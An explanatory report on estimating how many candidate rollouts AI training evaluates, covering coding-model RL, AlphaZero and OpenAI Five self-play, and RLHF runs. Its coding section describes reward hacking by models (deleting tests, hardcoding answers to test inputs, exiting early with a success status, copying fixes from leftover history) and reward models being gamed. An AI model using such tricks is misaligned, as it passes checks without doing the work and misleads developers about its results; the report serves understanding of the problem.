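# Estimating how many candidate rollouts frontier AI training evaluates

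## What a rollout is and why its count matters

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make behaviour like the high-scoring attempts more likely. The method has long been used in game-playing programs. Developers now also apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, after pre-training, in which the models learn from a huge fixed body of text by predicting the next word. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at AI labs and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, date the current wave to OpenAI's o1, a model that learned on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

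A rollout is one complete attempt that receives a score. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models rarely publish how many rollouts went into a given model, so anyone who wants the number has to decide what to count, which is not obvious, and then estimate it.

### The training loop

According to *Coding or Cheating?*, a 2026 investigation of coding models, developers usually turn a bug in an open-source program into a training task by combining three things: a copy of the code from some past date, a written description of the problem, and a set of tests that fail on the old code and pass once someone has fixed it. The model reads the description, opens files, edits them and stops. A program then runs the tests, which the model has not seen. The score might be 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails.

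The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible next output. Because it samples from those probabilities, sixteen attempts at the same bug produce sixteen different transcripts. Suppose three pass and thirteen fail. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the rest of its group by subtracting the group's average score, here 0.19, and dividing by the standard deviation, here 0.39. Each passing attempt gets a value of about +2.1 and each failing one about −0.5. The trainer then adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour, to make the outputs in the three passing transcripts more probable and those in the other thirteen less probable. If all sixteen pass or all sixteen fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

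The next attempts come from the changed policy. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a repeated loop of generating, evaluating and updating, and contrasts it with training on a fixed set of demonstrations. Because earlier rollouts help shape the policy, a rollout late in training is drawn from a different distribution than one at the start, and a plain count doesn't show this difference.

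### What the tests measure and what the developers want

The developers want a correct fix, but the tests only approximate that goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses r* for the reward function that expresses the designer's real preferences and r̂ for the proxy that the agent optimises instead. One of its examples is a coding agent whose proxy counts the unit tests it passes. Sometimes the gap between the two is small. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees remarked that many solutions will pass the unit tests, and some are better engineering than others. The gap is wider when a model deletes the tests, writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or makes the program exit early with a success status. A model can also copy the real fix if whoever built the task left the project's later history in the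 folder. These are all examples of reward hacking, which means earning a high proxy score in a way the developers did not intend.

Some of these gaps are easy for a rollout to hit. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) compared the patches from 873 training transcripts behind an open coding agent with the known correct patches by running both. In 19.4% of the transcripts, the two patches behaved differently on a case that the bug description covers. A language model's review classified 6.9% of the 873 as wrong fixes that the tests had rewarded, and this figure ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% across three reviewing models. A few dozen rollouts would probably be enough to hit flaws this common, so the rollout count starts to matter for rarer behaviour.

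People disagree about how rare and how strange the solutions that exploit an imperfect measure are. *Edge instantiation*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, holds that the highest-scoring solution under such a measure tends to be an odd extreme that the designers would not recognise as what they wanted, and that a system may move from normal-looking solutions to extreme ones as it becomes able to search more widely. One reassuring reply is that training may never find these extremes if it tries only a modest number of candidates. Alex Turner similarly argues, in the discussion of his post *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, that realistic minds avoid the worst of these difficulties, since they do not pick the single best-scoring plan out of all possible plans. Marklund and colleagues are far more worried, but still find in their mathematical model that limiting an agent's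 capabilities by the right amount averts catastrophe and leaves something valuable. The number of candidates is therefore relevant to the dispute but does not settle it, because following a gradient is almost always far more efficient than examining random points, as David Manheim notes in *What does optimization mean, again?* (2019).

### The basic formula

For a language model in the loop above, the arithmetic is short:

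total rollouts = training steps × prompts per step × group size

A training step is one update of the weights. A prompt is one task as the model receives it, here one bug with its code. The group size is the number of attempts at that prompt in one round. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product to measure how much sampling a run has done.

The rest of this report uses the example of an invented run with 1,000 training steps, 128 bugs per step and 16 attempts at each bug. That makes 2,048 rollouts per step and 2,048,000 in total.

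The formula assumes that each step uses a fresh batch, but many training setups generate one large batch, split it into pieces and update the weights once on each piece. If the hypothetical run split every batch of 2,048 rollouts into four, its 1,000 updates would need only 250 rounds of generation, for a total of 512,000 rollouts. Multiplying 1,000 steps by the full batch would overstate that total by a factor of four. When a technical report gives a step count and a batch size, it helps to check whether the batch size is per round of generation or per update.

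### Other things one could count

Suppose the invented run draws on 8,000 bugs, and an average attempt involves 30 tool calls (opening a file, running a command) and 20,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Counting bugs, attempts, tool calls or tokens then gives very different numbers for the same run, and each is the right one for some purpose.

| Unit | In the invented run | Use it to ask |
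|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 8,000 different bugs | How varied was the training, and how many separate sets of tests could contain a flaw? |
| Rollout | about 2 million | How many complete candidates did the proxy score? |
| Decision within a rollout | about 61 million tool calls | At how many points could an attempt have gone another way? |
| Token | about 41 billion | How much computation did generation take? |
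| Simulated move | none | How much look-ahead went into choosing each real move? |

The rollout is the natural unit to count in the dispute over extreme solutions because the grader normally scores the whole attempt. The 61 million tool calls are therefore not separate candidates, though they make the space of possible attempts much larger. In some setups the grader also scores intermediate steps, which makes the number of decisions more relevant.

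Cheng and colleagues prefer to count rollouts rather than tokens because nobody can reliably predict before a run how many tokens the model will produce, although tokens connect directly to cost. The length of an attempt also changes during training. In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) trained an open model on coding tasks and saw the number of tool calls per attempt climb from 20 to 51 during one run. When attempts lengthen like this, dividing the token total by the length of an early attempt overestimates the number of rollouts.

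A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, whether the attempt behind it took a hundred tokens or a million. Because attempts can be that long, a run can generate an enormous number of tokens but score rather few candidates. In pre-training, by contrast, the model learns from every token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that RL yields 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pre-training does.

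Game-playing systems that look ahead simulate moves before they act. The word "rollout" can mislead here, because in older Go programs it meant a fast random game that the program played out from the current position to guess who was winning. DeepMind (2017) used that meaning when it announced that its Go system AlphaGo Zero used no rollouts. The system still learned by playing complete games against itself, and each of those games is a rollout in the sense used here.

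### Generated, used, and in which run

The formula gives the number of rollouts that reach the trainer only if every rollout does, and often many do not. Chen and colleagues describe two runs that lost many rollouts, for different reasons.

In one, the model wrote long answers of very uneven length. To avoid waiting for the slowest, the system launched more attempts than it needed. Once it had enough, it discarded those that were unfinished or had crashed, which were 60% of the attempts launched. If the invented run did the same, it would launch about 5.1 million attempts to obtain its 2 million. The surplus would add to the electricity bill but hardly affect what the proxy could find, because an attempt that never receives a score is not a candidate.

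In the other run the tasks were too easy. For 55% of the problems, on average, every attempt in the group passed, so the group produced no learning signal even though the grader had scored it. If the invented run dropped such groups at the same rate and replaced them with others, its 2 million used rollouts would correspond to roughly 4.6 million scored ones. The scored count is the better measure of how widely the run searched, though only the used rollouts changed the weights. An exploit found in a group where every attempt passed would not have been reinforced, since it scored no better than the honest fixes in the same group.

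Counts can also be too high. Gholipour and colleagues list methods that store old rollouts and train on them again. A rollout used in three updates is still one candidate, but adding up the trainer's batches would count it three times.

The count also depends on which runs are included. Epoch AI defines the final training run as the one that produced the released version of a model, which excludes the experimental runs that prepare for it. It found that final runs took a minority of the computation used for research and development at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rollouts across all of a company's research could well be several times those in the final run. But they can't be estimated by scaling up in proportion to computation, because much of the rest went to other work, such as generating synthetic data and experiments with pre-training.

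For most purposes, the count should include the final run and any earlier run whose weights it started from, because attempts in abandoned experiments never updated the released model's weights. Those experiments still influence the model indirectly, since researchers keep the settings that scored well and drop the others. This is also a search guided by a proxy, though with far fewer candidates. But researchers also repair graders when they catch a model cheating, which makes the proxy harder to exploit.

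### The total and the attempts at one task

The invented run makes 2 million attempts, spread across 8,000 bugs. Its 1,000 steps use 128,000 prompts, so each bug comes up 16 times. The policy makes 16 attempts each time, for a total of 256 per bug, but only 16 of those come from the same version of the policy.

Whether a model can learn a particular hard task in training depends on the number of rollouts per task. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts, since without a success it has nothing to imitate. Cheng and colleagues found that larger groups help on hard problems mainly because they are more likely to include a rare success. With a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, they tried groups of up to 2,048 rollouts and saw no improvement beyond 512.

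For exploits, the relevant number depends on where the flaw is. Suppose one of the 8,000 bugs has a faulty test, and each attempt at that bug has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the fault. Over 256 attempts, the chance of finding it at least once is about 0.03%. If the fault is instead in the program that grades attempts at all 8,000 bugs, every attempt has that same one-in-a-million chance, and the chance of finding it at least once over 2,048,000 attempts is about 87%. Both calculations assume that attempts are independent draws from a fixed policy, which is false of training. The assumption is most misleading in the second case, because once the trainer has reinforced a trick that works on every bug, the next attempt at any other bug is more likely to use it.

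## How to count games in self-play systems

Some of the best-documented rollout counts come from programs that learned board games and video games through self-play, that is, by playing against copies of themselves. Each complete game is one rollout. The systems below date from 2017 to 2019 and are no longer current. OpenAI, for example, retired its Dota 2 program in April 2019, days after it beat the world champions. These systems are still useful for practicing estimation because their developers published enough figures to check one against another.

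### AlphaZero's chess run

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, started from random play, knowing only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 44 million training games of chess in nine hours and 24 million of shogi in twelve. DeepMind trained separate networks for chess and shogi, so these are rollout counts for two runs and should not be added together.

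Before each move, the program ran 800 simulations. Each followed a line of play from the current position to one the search had not yet examined, where a neural network estimated who was winning. The program then picked a move with probability proportional to the number of simulations that had passed through it. A finished game scored 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The trainer adjusted the network to predict that score better and to favour the moves the search had favoured.

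AlphaZero's trainer took 700,000 steps, each on a mini-batch of 4,096 positions sampled from the games, or 2.87 billion positions in total. Converting games to simulations also requires the length of a game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts a usual chess game at 80 moves and a Go game at 150. AlphaZero's chess run therefore comes to 44 million games × 80 moves × 800 simulations per move, or about 2.8 trillion simulations.

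The figure of 80 moves counts each player's turn separately. Chess players call a pair of turns one move, which is why OpenAI (2018) wrote that chess usually ends before 40 moves. Using 40 here would halve the answer.

The hardware figures provide a check on the figure of 80 moves per game. DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate games, and each move took 40 milliseconds. If each chip worked on one move at a time without pausing, nine hours would yield 4.05 billion moves, or 92 per game. The same calculation for shogi gives about 112. Since 92 is close to 80, the total number of simulations was probably around 3 trillion.

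| Unit | AlphaZero's chess run |
|---|---|
| Training steps | 700,000 |
| Games | 44 million |
| Positions sampled for training | 2.9 billion |
| Moves played | 3.5 to 4.1 billion |
| Simulations | 2.8 to 3.2 trillion |

There are at least 64,000 simulations per game, so counting simulations instead of games raises the estimate by almost five orders of magnitude.

### Simulations as candidates

The 44 million games are a better starting point than the 2.8 trillion simulations for estimating how far training reaches into extreme scores. Most simulations stop in the middle of a game and receive only the network's guess instead of the real score. AlphaZero also made about 3.5 billion separate choices, each among the roughly 35 legal moves in a typical chess position, rather than choosing one line out of 2.8 trillion. It used 800 simulations per choice to judge those moves. The search's findings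 did accumulate, because training taught the network to prefer the moves the search had chosen, so later searches started with a stronger network.

Simulations are the right unit for asking whether the search exploits mistakes in the network's estimate. That estimate is an imperfect proxy for the result of the game, and every simulation could reach a position the network overrates, a risk that Silver and colleagues discuss. Alpha-beta search, the method in most strong chess programs, assumes the best reply at every turn and passes a single position's value up to the move under consideration, so it passes the largest errors up too. AlphaZero averages over all the positions it has examined in a branch, so the errors tend to cancel. The way a search combines its scores can therefore matter as much as the number of scores it collects.

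Evaluating more candidates also does not necessarily produce a better result. In a 100-game chess match, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading alpha-beta program, examined about 70 million. AlphaZero lost no games, apparently because its network directed the search to more promising lines.

### Two counts for Go

The 2017 AlphaZero preprint gives 21 million training games of Go in 34 hours. The final version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018), gives 13 days for the Go run. In *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a post to a computer-Go mailing list, Yamashita (2019) compared the training tables and found that the number of Go games had risen to 140 million, while the chess and shogi figures were unchanged. He asked whether the difference was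 a typo.

The final paper's figure of 13 days for Go training is probably not a typo, because DeepMind (2018) also gave 13 days in its own announcement and other figures changed consistently with it. In the preprint, AlphaZero took 8 hours and 165,000 training steps to overtake the program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. In the final paper, it took 30 hours but only 74,000 steps. In each version, the training speed up to that point roughly matches the speed over the full run, at about 20,600 steps an hour in the preprint and between 2,200 and 2,500 in the final paper. The hardware check also gives plausible game lengths for both, with 146 moves in the preprint and 201 in the final paper. DeepMind most likely retrained the Go network with 200 games for each training step instead of 30. The final paper also lists 16 chips for the training steps, down from 64, which would help to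 explain the slower pace.

Both counts can therefore be right, each for its own run. The two versions have the same number of steps and the same batch size, which together give 2.87 billion positions. Dividing that by 150 moves per game gives 19 million games, which is close for the first run but too low by a factor of seven for the second, where the trainer sampled only about 20 positions from an average game. Estimating the number of games from the batch size also requires knowing what share of the positions the trainer used.

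An estimate based on a preprint should be labelled as such, and it is worth checking for a later version before using the number. Other papers can keep repeating the old figure after it has been revised. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), which describes Facebook's open reimplementation of AlphaZero, cites the *Science* paper but gives AlphaZero's ratio as 30 games per mini-batch, which is the preprint's figure. It reports 13 for its own run, which is a little under half of AlphaZero's ratio in the preprint and a fifteenth of the ratio in the final paper.

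### AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, also has two counts, in this case because they come from networks of different sizes. The summary of *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017) gives five million games of self-play, and McAllester's lecture slides, *AlphaZero Results* (2020), give a more exact 4.9 million, played in three days. A news report, *Self taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*, gives 30 million games in 40 days. The larger count is for a network with twice as many layers, so anyone quoting a count for "AlphaGo Zero" should say which network it refers to.

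The program ran 1,600 simulations per move, according to lecture notes from Rose-Hulman (2024). Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* gives that figure per game, which would total 7.8 billion simulations over the three days. At 150 moves a game, the actual total is about 1.2 trillion.

AlphaGo Zero also played games that self-play counts leave out. After every 1,000 training steps, an evaluator matched the new network against the current best one over 400 games, and the new network replaced it if it won at least 55%. Over 700,000 steps, this added 280,000 games, about 6% more than the 4.9 million self-play games. These games were not used for training, but their results determined which network generated the next self-play games, so they were part of the search. Position counts can also mislead, because AlphaGo Zero's developers rotated and reflected each board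 to get eight training examples from one position, which added no games.

Tian and colleagues trained ELF OpenGo for 1.5 million mini-batches on about 20 million games. Their hardware figures are consistent with this count, since 2,000 graphics processors each making roughly one move a second for 16 days would produce about 138 moves per game. They released the network from mini-batch 1.29 million, so only about 17 million games went into the released version. Their paper uses "rollout" to mean a single simulation, so its figure of 1,600 rollouts per move is not a count of games.

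The last column below assumes 80 moves for a game of chess, 112 for shogi and 150 for Go.

| Run | Games | Duration | Simulations per move | Simulations in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days | 1,600 | 1.2 trillion |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | about 30 million | 40 days | 1,600 | 7 trillion |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 800 | 2.8 trillion |
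| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 800 | 2.2 trillion |
| AlphaZero, Go (2017) | 21 million | 34 hours | 800 | 2.5 trillion |
| AlphaZero, Go (2018) | 140 million | 13 days | 800 | 17 trillion |
| ELF OpenGo | about 20 million | 16 days | 1,600 | 4.8 trillion |

### From years of play to games

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, without any look-ahead search, so there are no simulations to count. OpenAI did not report the number of games, but it did report about 45,000 years of self-play over ten months. At 45 minutes a game, that is about 526 million games.

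This conversion depends on whether a year means a year of game time or a year of play by one bot. In 2018 OpenAI said that the system played 180 years' worth of games a day, and The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) explained that the figure becomes 900 years if one counts each of the five bots separately. The 180 years are therefore game time. The 45,000 years very likely are too, since OpenAI put the average at 250 years a day. If those were years of play by individual bots, the system would have played only 50 years of games a day, far below its 2018 pace. At 250 years a day, 45,000 years of games would take 180 days, not ten months. Berner and colleagues confirm that training ran for 180 days and that restarts and reversals took up the rest of the ten months.

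The length of a game is less certain. Berner and colleagues list 24 matches against strong human players, which lasted 31 minutes on average, although several ended early when a team surrendered. If training games were that short, the total would be about 760 million.

The paper's training data give a separate estimate. The abstract reports batches of about 2 million frames every 2 seconds. The game engine runs at 30 frames a second, but OpenAI Five acted only on every fourth frame, which the paper calls a timestep. The paper also gives batch sizes of 1 to 3 million timesteps, so the abstract's "frame" must be a timestep. Each timestep includes all five heroes on a team, so there is no need to divide by five. A 45-minute game has about 20,000 timesteps. At one million timesteps a second, 180 days of training comes to about 780 million games. Misreading a frame as an engine frame would give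 190 million, and assuming that training never stopped during the ten months would give 1.3 billion.

Another estimate comes from a log of changes to the system, which shows 220,000 iterations by early April 2019. Each iteration had 32 training steps, which makes about 7 million steps. At 1 to 3 million timesteps per step, the trainer consumed the equivalent of 350 million to 1.1 billion games, or 700 million at the abstract's figure of 2 million timesteps. But the trainer sometimes used data more than once. The average number of uses varied between 0.8 and 2.7 over the run, and at 1.3 the 700 million would shrink to about 540 million distinct games. That number would fall by almost half if both teams in a self-play game each supplied their own timesteps. A fair summary is about 500 million games, give or take a factor of two.

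The policy changed during most of these games. The machines that ran them sent off data every 256 timesteps and fetched new weights about once a minute. They ran the game at half speed, so a 45-minute game took 90 minutes, and dozens of successive versions of the policy might play parts of it. The network could also change mid-game in ELF OpenGo.

Berner and colleagues later trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of the game and settings. It trained for roughly 56,000 iterations with a batch of 983,040 timesteps, which by the same arithmetic is about 90 million games. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five after training on about a sixth as many games. A count of rollouts is therefore a poor guide to how much training has raised the score unless the two runs used similar methods.

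Games would be harder to count for AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II. It learned in a league of several agents, some of which trained to beat particular others. Counting only the strongest agent's games would leave out other games that trained its opponents, while counting all the league's games would include many that the strongest agent never played.

### When the score is a win

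In chess, shogi and Go, training rewards the result under the rules, and the developers also want the program to win under the rules, so even a bizarre move is good if it wins. A coding model can score as well by deleting its unit tests as by fixing the bug, but a chess program has no such shortcut as long as the software that applies the rules is correct. Deeper search therefore mostly finds better play. AlphaZero became very strong at chess by playing 44 million games, which is evidence about scale but little evidence of what 44 million attempts would find if the reward were a flawed proxy for what the developers want.

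Even in Go, the score can differ slightly from the goal. Tian and colleagues let their program resign hopeless games to save computation, and accepted that 5% of resignations would be mistaken. Early in training, the network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon, and the recorded results then seemed to confirm the error. They corrected this by sampling equal numbers of games won by Black and by White.

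Self-play results are also only a proxy for how well a system plays against other opponents. ELF OpenGo never fully mastered ladders, long forced sequences that human beginners learn early. OpenAI Five played a fifth of its training games against older versions of itself to avoid learning tricks that worked only against the latest version. After several hundred million training games, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, but 29 teams still beat it.

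OpenAI Five is the closest of these systems to the language-model case because it trained on a proxy. Its reward included points for gold, experience and damaged buildings as well as for victory. OpenAI subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's own, to keep the two sides from finding situations that benefited both. Still, at one stage all five heroes learned to stay together in one part of the map, which earned more in the short term but gave up resources elsewhere. For a time, a bug also imposed a large penalty for reaching level 25. Berner and colleagues found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero raised its win rate to about 55% against the unmodified version. The proxy score hardly changed, which they believe is why training had missed the improvement.

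These flaws made the agent play somewhat worse, but it still became good enough to beat the world champions. One reason may be that most of what was rewarded does help a team win. The developers also kept testing successive versions in full games, where only the result counted. In a small run that based rewards only on winning or losing, the agent learned to beat a hand-written program consistently but needed far more games.

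## How to count completions in training on human preferences

Most requests to a chatbot have no definite result like a win or loss in Go. No program can check whether a summary is clear or a letter is tactful, so developers train models on human judgements of such answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each scored completion counts as one rollout here. A completion is the text a model writes in reply to one prompt.

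### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several model-written answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score. The difference between two answers' scores predicts how likely a person is to prefer the higher-scoring one, with a difference of 1 meaning a probability of about 73%. In the last stage, the model being trained, called the policy, answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers without human judges, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy to score higher.

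Each stage has its own count:

| Stage | Prompts | Answers | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples | about 13,000 | about 13,000 | wrote the answers |
| Training the reward model | 33,207 | 133,000 to 299,000 | ranked the answers |
| Training the policy | 31,144 | 256,000 | none |

The last row gives the rollout count, 256,000. The paper calls each rollout an episode, which consists of one prompt, one answer and one score. The policy generated 512 answers per round, so there were 500 rounds, and each prompt was used about eight times. Each round supplied data for eight updates, so multiplying the run's 4,000 updates by 512 would overstate the count eightfold. OpenAI also mixed in about 2 million passages of ordinary pre-training text to keep the model from getting worse at standard language tests. These passages were not scored, so they are not rollouts.

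For a single InstructGPT model, people and the reward model judged comparable numbers of answers, even though a reward model is meant to save human labour. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gives the range in the table, and the reward model's count of 256,000 falls within it. The reward model's count is clearly higher only when several runs are added together. OpenAI trained policies of three sizes against the same reward model, which scored at least 768,000 answers in total, but the count for each policy is still 256,000.

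### Rejection sampling and Llama 2

An alternative to PPO is rejection sampling. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the steps, the developer picks a set of prompts, has the model write several completions to each, ranks them with a reward model and trains the model to imitate the best ones. The count is

completions scored = prompts × samples per prompt, added up over all rounds

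The completions that the model imitates are only a small part of this total. With ten samples per prompt, the reward model scores ten completions for each one the model imitates.

Meta used both methods for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), it trained five successive versions, the early ones with rejection sampling alone and the last with rejection sampling followed by PPO. Each PPO round had 512 completions and the runs lasted 200 to 400 rounds, for a total of 102,400 to 204,800 completions per run. At about 330 seconds a round, a run took 18 to 37 hours for the largest model.

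The rejection-sampling completions are harder to count because the paper's description gives neither the number of prompts nor the number of samples per prompt, K. One of its charts shows how the best score among N samples rises as N goes from 1 to 100, which suggests the range Meta considered. If K was 10, about 20,000 prompts would produce as many completions as the longest PPO run. Meta had far more prompts than that available, since its annotators wrote one for each of more than a million comparisons. Rejection sampling therefore probably made up most of the total, but its share is unknown.

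After the third version had lost some skills, such as rhyming, Meta began to train on the best samples from all earlier rounds as well as the latest. A sample reused in a later round still counts as one completion. Meta did rejection sampling only with the largest model, and trained the smaller ones to imitate the answers that a reward model had selected from the largest model's attempts.

Llama 2 is an even larger exception than InstructGPT to the expectation that people see fewer responses than the reward model. Meta collected 1,418,091 human comparisons of two responses each, or about 2.8 million responses. That is roughly 14 times as many as the reward model scored in the longest PPO run.

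### Preference stages in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes open models that went through a preference stage before training on instructions, mathematics and code. The preference stage used 128 prompts per step, eight completions per prompt and about 800 steps, for a total of about 819,000 completions. NVIDIA made one update per batch, so the number of steps needs no correction. This total assumes that the stated batch size of 128 counts prompts, as it does in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025).

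The reward model learned from 82,000 pairs of answers. About 46,000 of these pairs came from two public datasets of human judgements, so people judged about 92,000 answers. NVIDIA generated most or all of the other pairs by getting a stronger model to write a bad answer and a weaker one to write a good answer. The reward model then scored about nine times as many answers in a single run as people had judged.

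For the models that always reason before answering, even 819,000 is too low a count of the completions the reward model scored. NVIDIA used the same reward model in the next stage, together with a program that checks whether an answer obeys explicit instructions. That stage ran for another 800 or so steps with the same batch settings, which brings the total to at least 1.6 million. Counting only the stage with "human feedback" in its name would miss about half of these completions.

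Amazon's recipe is much shorter. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes seven successive stages of reinforcement learning on an open model, ending with the preference stage. Each round of that stage used 768 prompts and five completions per prompt, and Amazon released the model from iteration 29, which makes 111,360 completions if an iteration is a round of generation. It almost certainly is, rather than an update, because each round fed two updates, so the number of updates after a complete round would be even. The run drew about 22,000 prompts, less than a third of the 75,815 available. Amazon used an open reward model and only the prompts from a public preference dataset, and collected no human judgements of its own.

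Some developers now replace the reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In the usual set-up, described in *Focal Reward* (2026), a language model marks each completion on every criterion, and the completion's score is a weighted sum of those marks. *MatrixReward* (2026) reports a small experiment of this kind, with 2,560 prompts and eight completions per prompt on each of three passes. That makes 61,440 completions, or 128 per step over 480 steps.

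| Run | Calculation | Completions |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 512 × 500 | 256,000 |
| Llama 2, PPO only (2023) | 512 × 200 to 400 | 102,000 to 205,000 |
| Nemotron-Cascade, first preference stage (2025) | 128 × 8 × 800 | 819,000 |
| Rufus-Air, preference stage (2026) | 768 × 5 × 29 | 111,000 |
| MatrixReward experiment (2026) | 2,560 × 8 × 3 | 61,000 |

These counts show no clear growth since 2022. Five runs are a small sample, and none is from a recent closed model, so a frontier developer's preference stage could be much larger. But the published evidence gives no reason to assume so, and a few hundred thousand completions seems a reasonable first guess.

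Completions have become much longer. OpenAI capped InstructGPT's answers at about 1,000 tokens. The cap was 12,000 for Nemotron-Cascade and 30,000 for Rufus-Air, since both models write out their reasoning before answering. A preference stage can therefore use far more computation than InstructGPT's did in 2022 without scoring more candidates.

The methods have changed more than the scale. Nemotron-Cascade and Rufus-Air both use GRPO instead of PPO, which is why they sample five or eight completions per prompt at a time, where InstructGPT and Llama 2's PPO stage sampled one. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) notes that PPO needs four models in memory at once, and describes an alternative that uses fewer resources, direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the policy directly on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, without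 a separate reward model. In its basic form, the policy generates no new completions during training, so the stage adds no rollouts. In mathematics and programming, verifiable rewards have largely replaced learned ones.

### Comparisons, criteria and repeated passes

Comparing answers in pairs produces many more judgements than answers. Some of OpenAI's contractors ranked nine answers at a time, which yields 36 pairs. InstructGPT's 33,207 ranked prompts had between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, but at most 299,000 answers.

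The same problem now arises inside the training loop. *Nemotron 3 Nano* uses a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about two answers before scoring both. With 16 completions per prompt, comparing every pair would take 120 judgements. To save computation, NVIDIA arranged the completions in a circle and compared each with the next, which takes 16 judgements. Its later *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) went back to comparing all pairs. For a group of 16, counting judgements as rollouts would overstate the total by a factor of 7.5 if all pairs are compared, but would give the right total by coincidence if the circular method is used. NVIDIA also trained the generative reward model by reinforcement learning, with eight attempts per prompt, but those are rollouts of the judge and don't belong in the policy's total.

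Rubrics also multiply the number of marks. *MatrixReward* has three to five criteria per prompt, so marking each completion once on every criterion would produce between 184,000 and 307,000 marks for 61,440 completions.

Counting prompts instead of completions undercounts. For *MatrixReward* it would give 2,560, too low by a factor of 24. This mistake is especially easy to make with datasets built by rejection sampling, because they leave out the rejected answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trains one of its models on a public set of 26,194 answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Whoever built the dataset must have scored about 157,000 answers.

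That model and the one in *MatrixReward* each made three passes, or epochs, over their data. In *MatrixReward* the policy generated new completions on every pass, which tripled the total. The other model went through the same stored answers each time, so its second and third passes added no candidates. When a paper reports several epochs, the count therefore depends on whether the model generated new completions in each one.

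### Why developers keep the stage short

A reward model predicts human preferences imperfectly, even for the kind of answers it was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues found that theirs predicted the choices of the contractors who had trained it 72% of the time, about as often as the contractors agreed with one another. Meta's helpfulness model picked the response people preferred 81% of the time when they found it significantly better, but only 55% when they saw hardly any difference.

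The reward model's accuracy then falls as the policy changes. Training pushes the policy towards answers that score well, including kinds that were rare or absent in the human comparisons. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly unless it learns from the new outputs. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that training often became unstable or even collapsed when prompts were unlike those in the reward model's training data. When Amazon tried a more complex set of prompts for Rufus-Air, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.

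Chang and colleagues say they put the preference stage last for this reason, since doing so shortens the time the policy trains under a reward it can game. Other developers limit how far the policy moves. OpenAI and Meta both subtracted a penalty from the reward as the policy's output probabilities drifted from the starting model's. Meta also used held-out tests to decide when to stop.

But a longer stage is possible with a stronger reward model. NVIDIA used no such penalty and put the preference stage first, relying on a large reward model and on prompts from that model's own training data. Scores rose by 18 to 20 points on a benchmark of chat quality but fell by 12 to 21 points on a test of precise instruction following. NVIDIA attributes the drop partly to a conflict between the qualities people like and strict adherence to constraints. The next stage had to restore instruction following.

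To address this, Meta collected new comparisons every week, using responses from its latest models, and retrained the reward model before the next round. It also checked the policy's scores against a second reward model, trained on more general data, and found no sign that they were drifting away from human preferences. A million completions spread over five successive reward models give the policy much less opportunity to exploit the flaws of any one of them than a million scored by the same model. When a developer has retrained the reward model during training, it therefore makes sense to count the completions for each version separately.

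## How to count completions in reasoning training from published settings

Developers have less reason to keep training short when completions are scored by a program that checks mathematics answers or runs code against tests than when they are scored by a reward model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, relied on such checks alone for its reasoning model R1-Zero. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that learned reward models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. R1-Zero's training involved scoring about 21 times as many completions as InstructGPT's.

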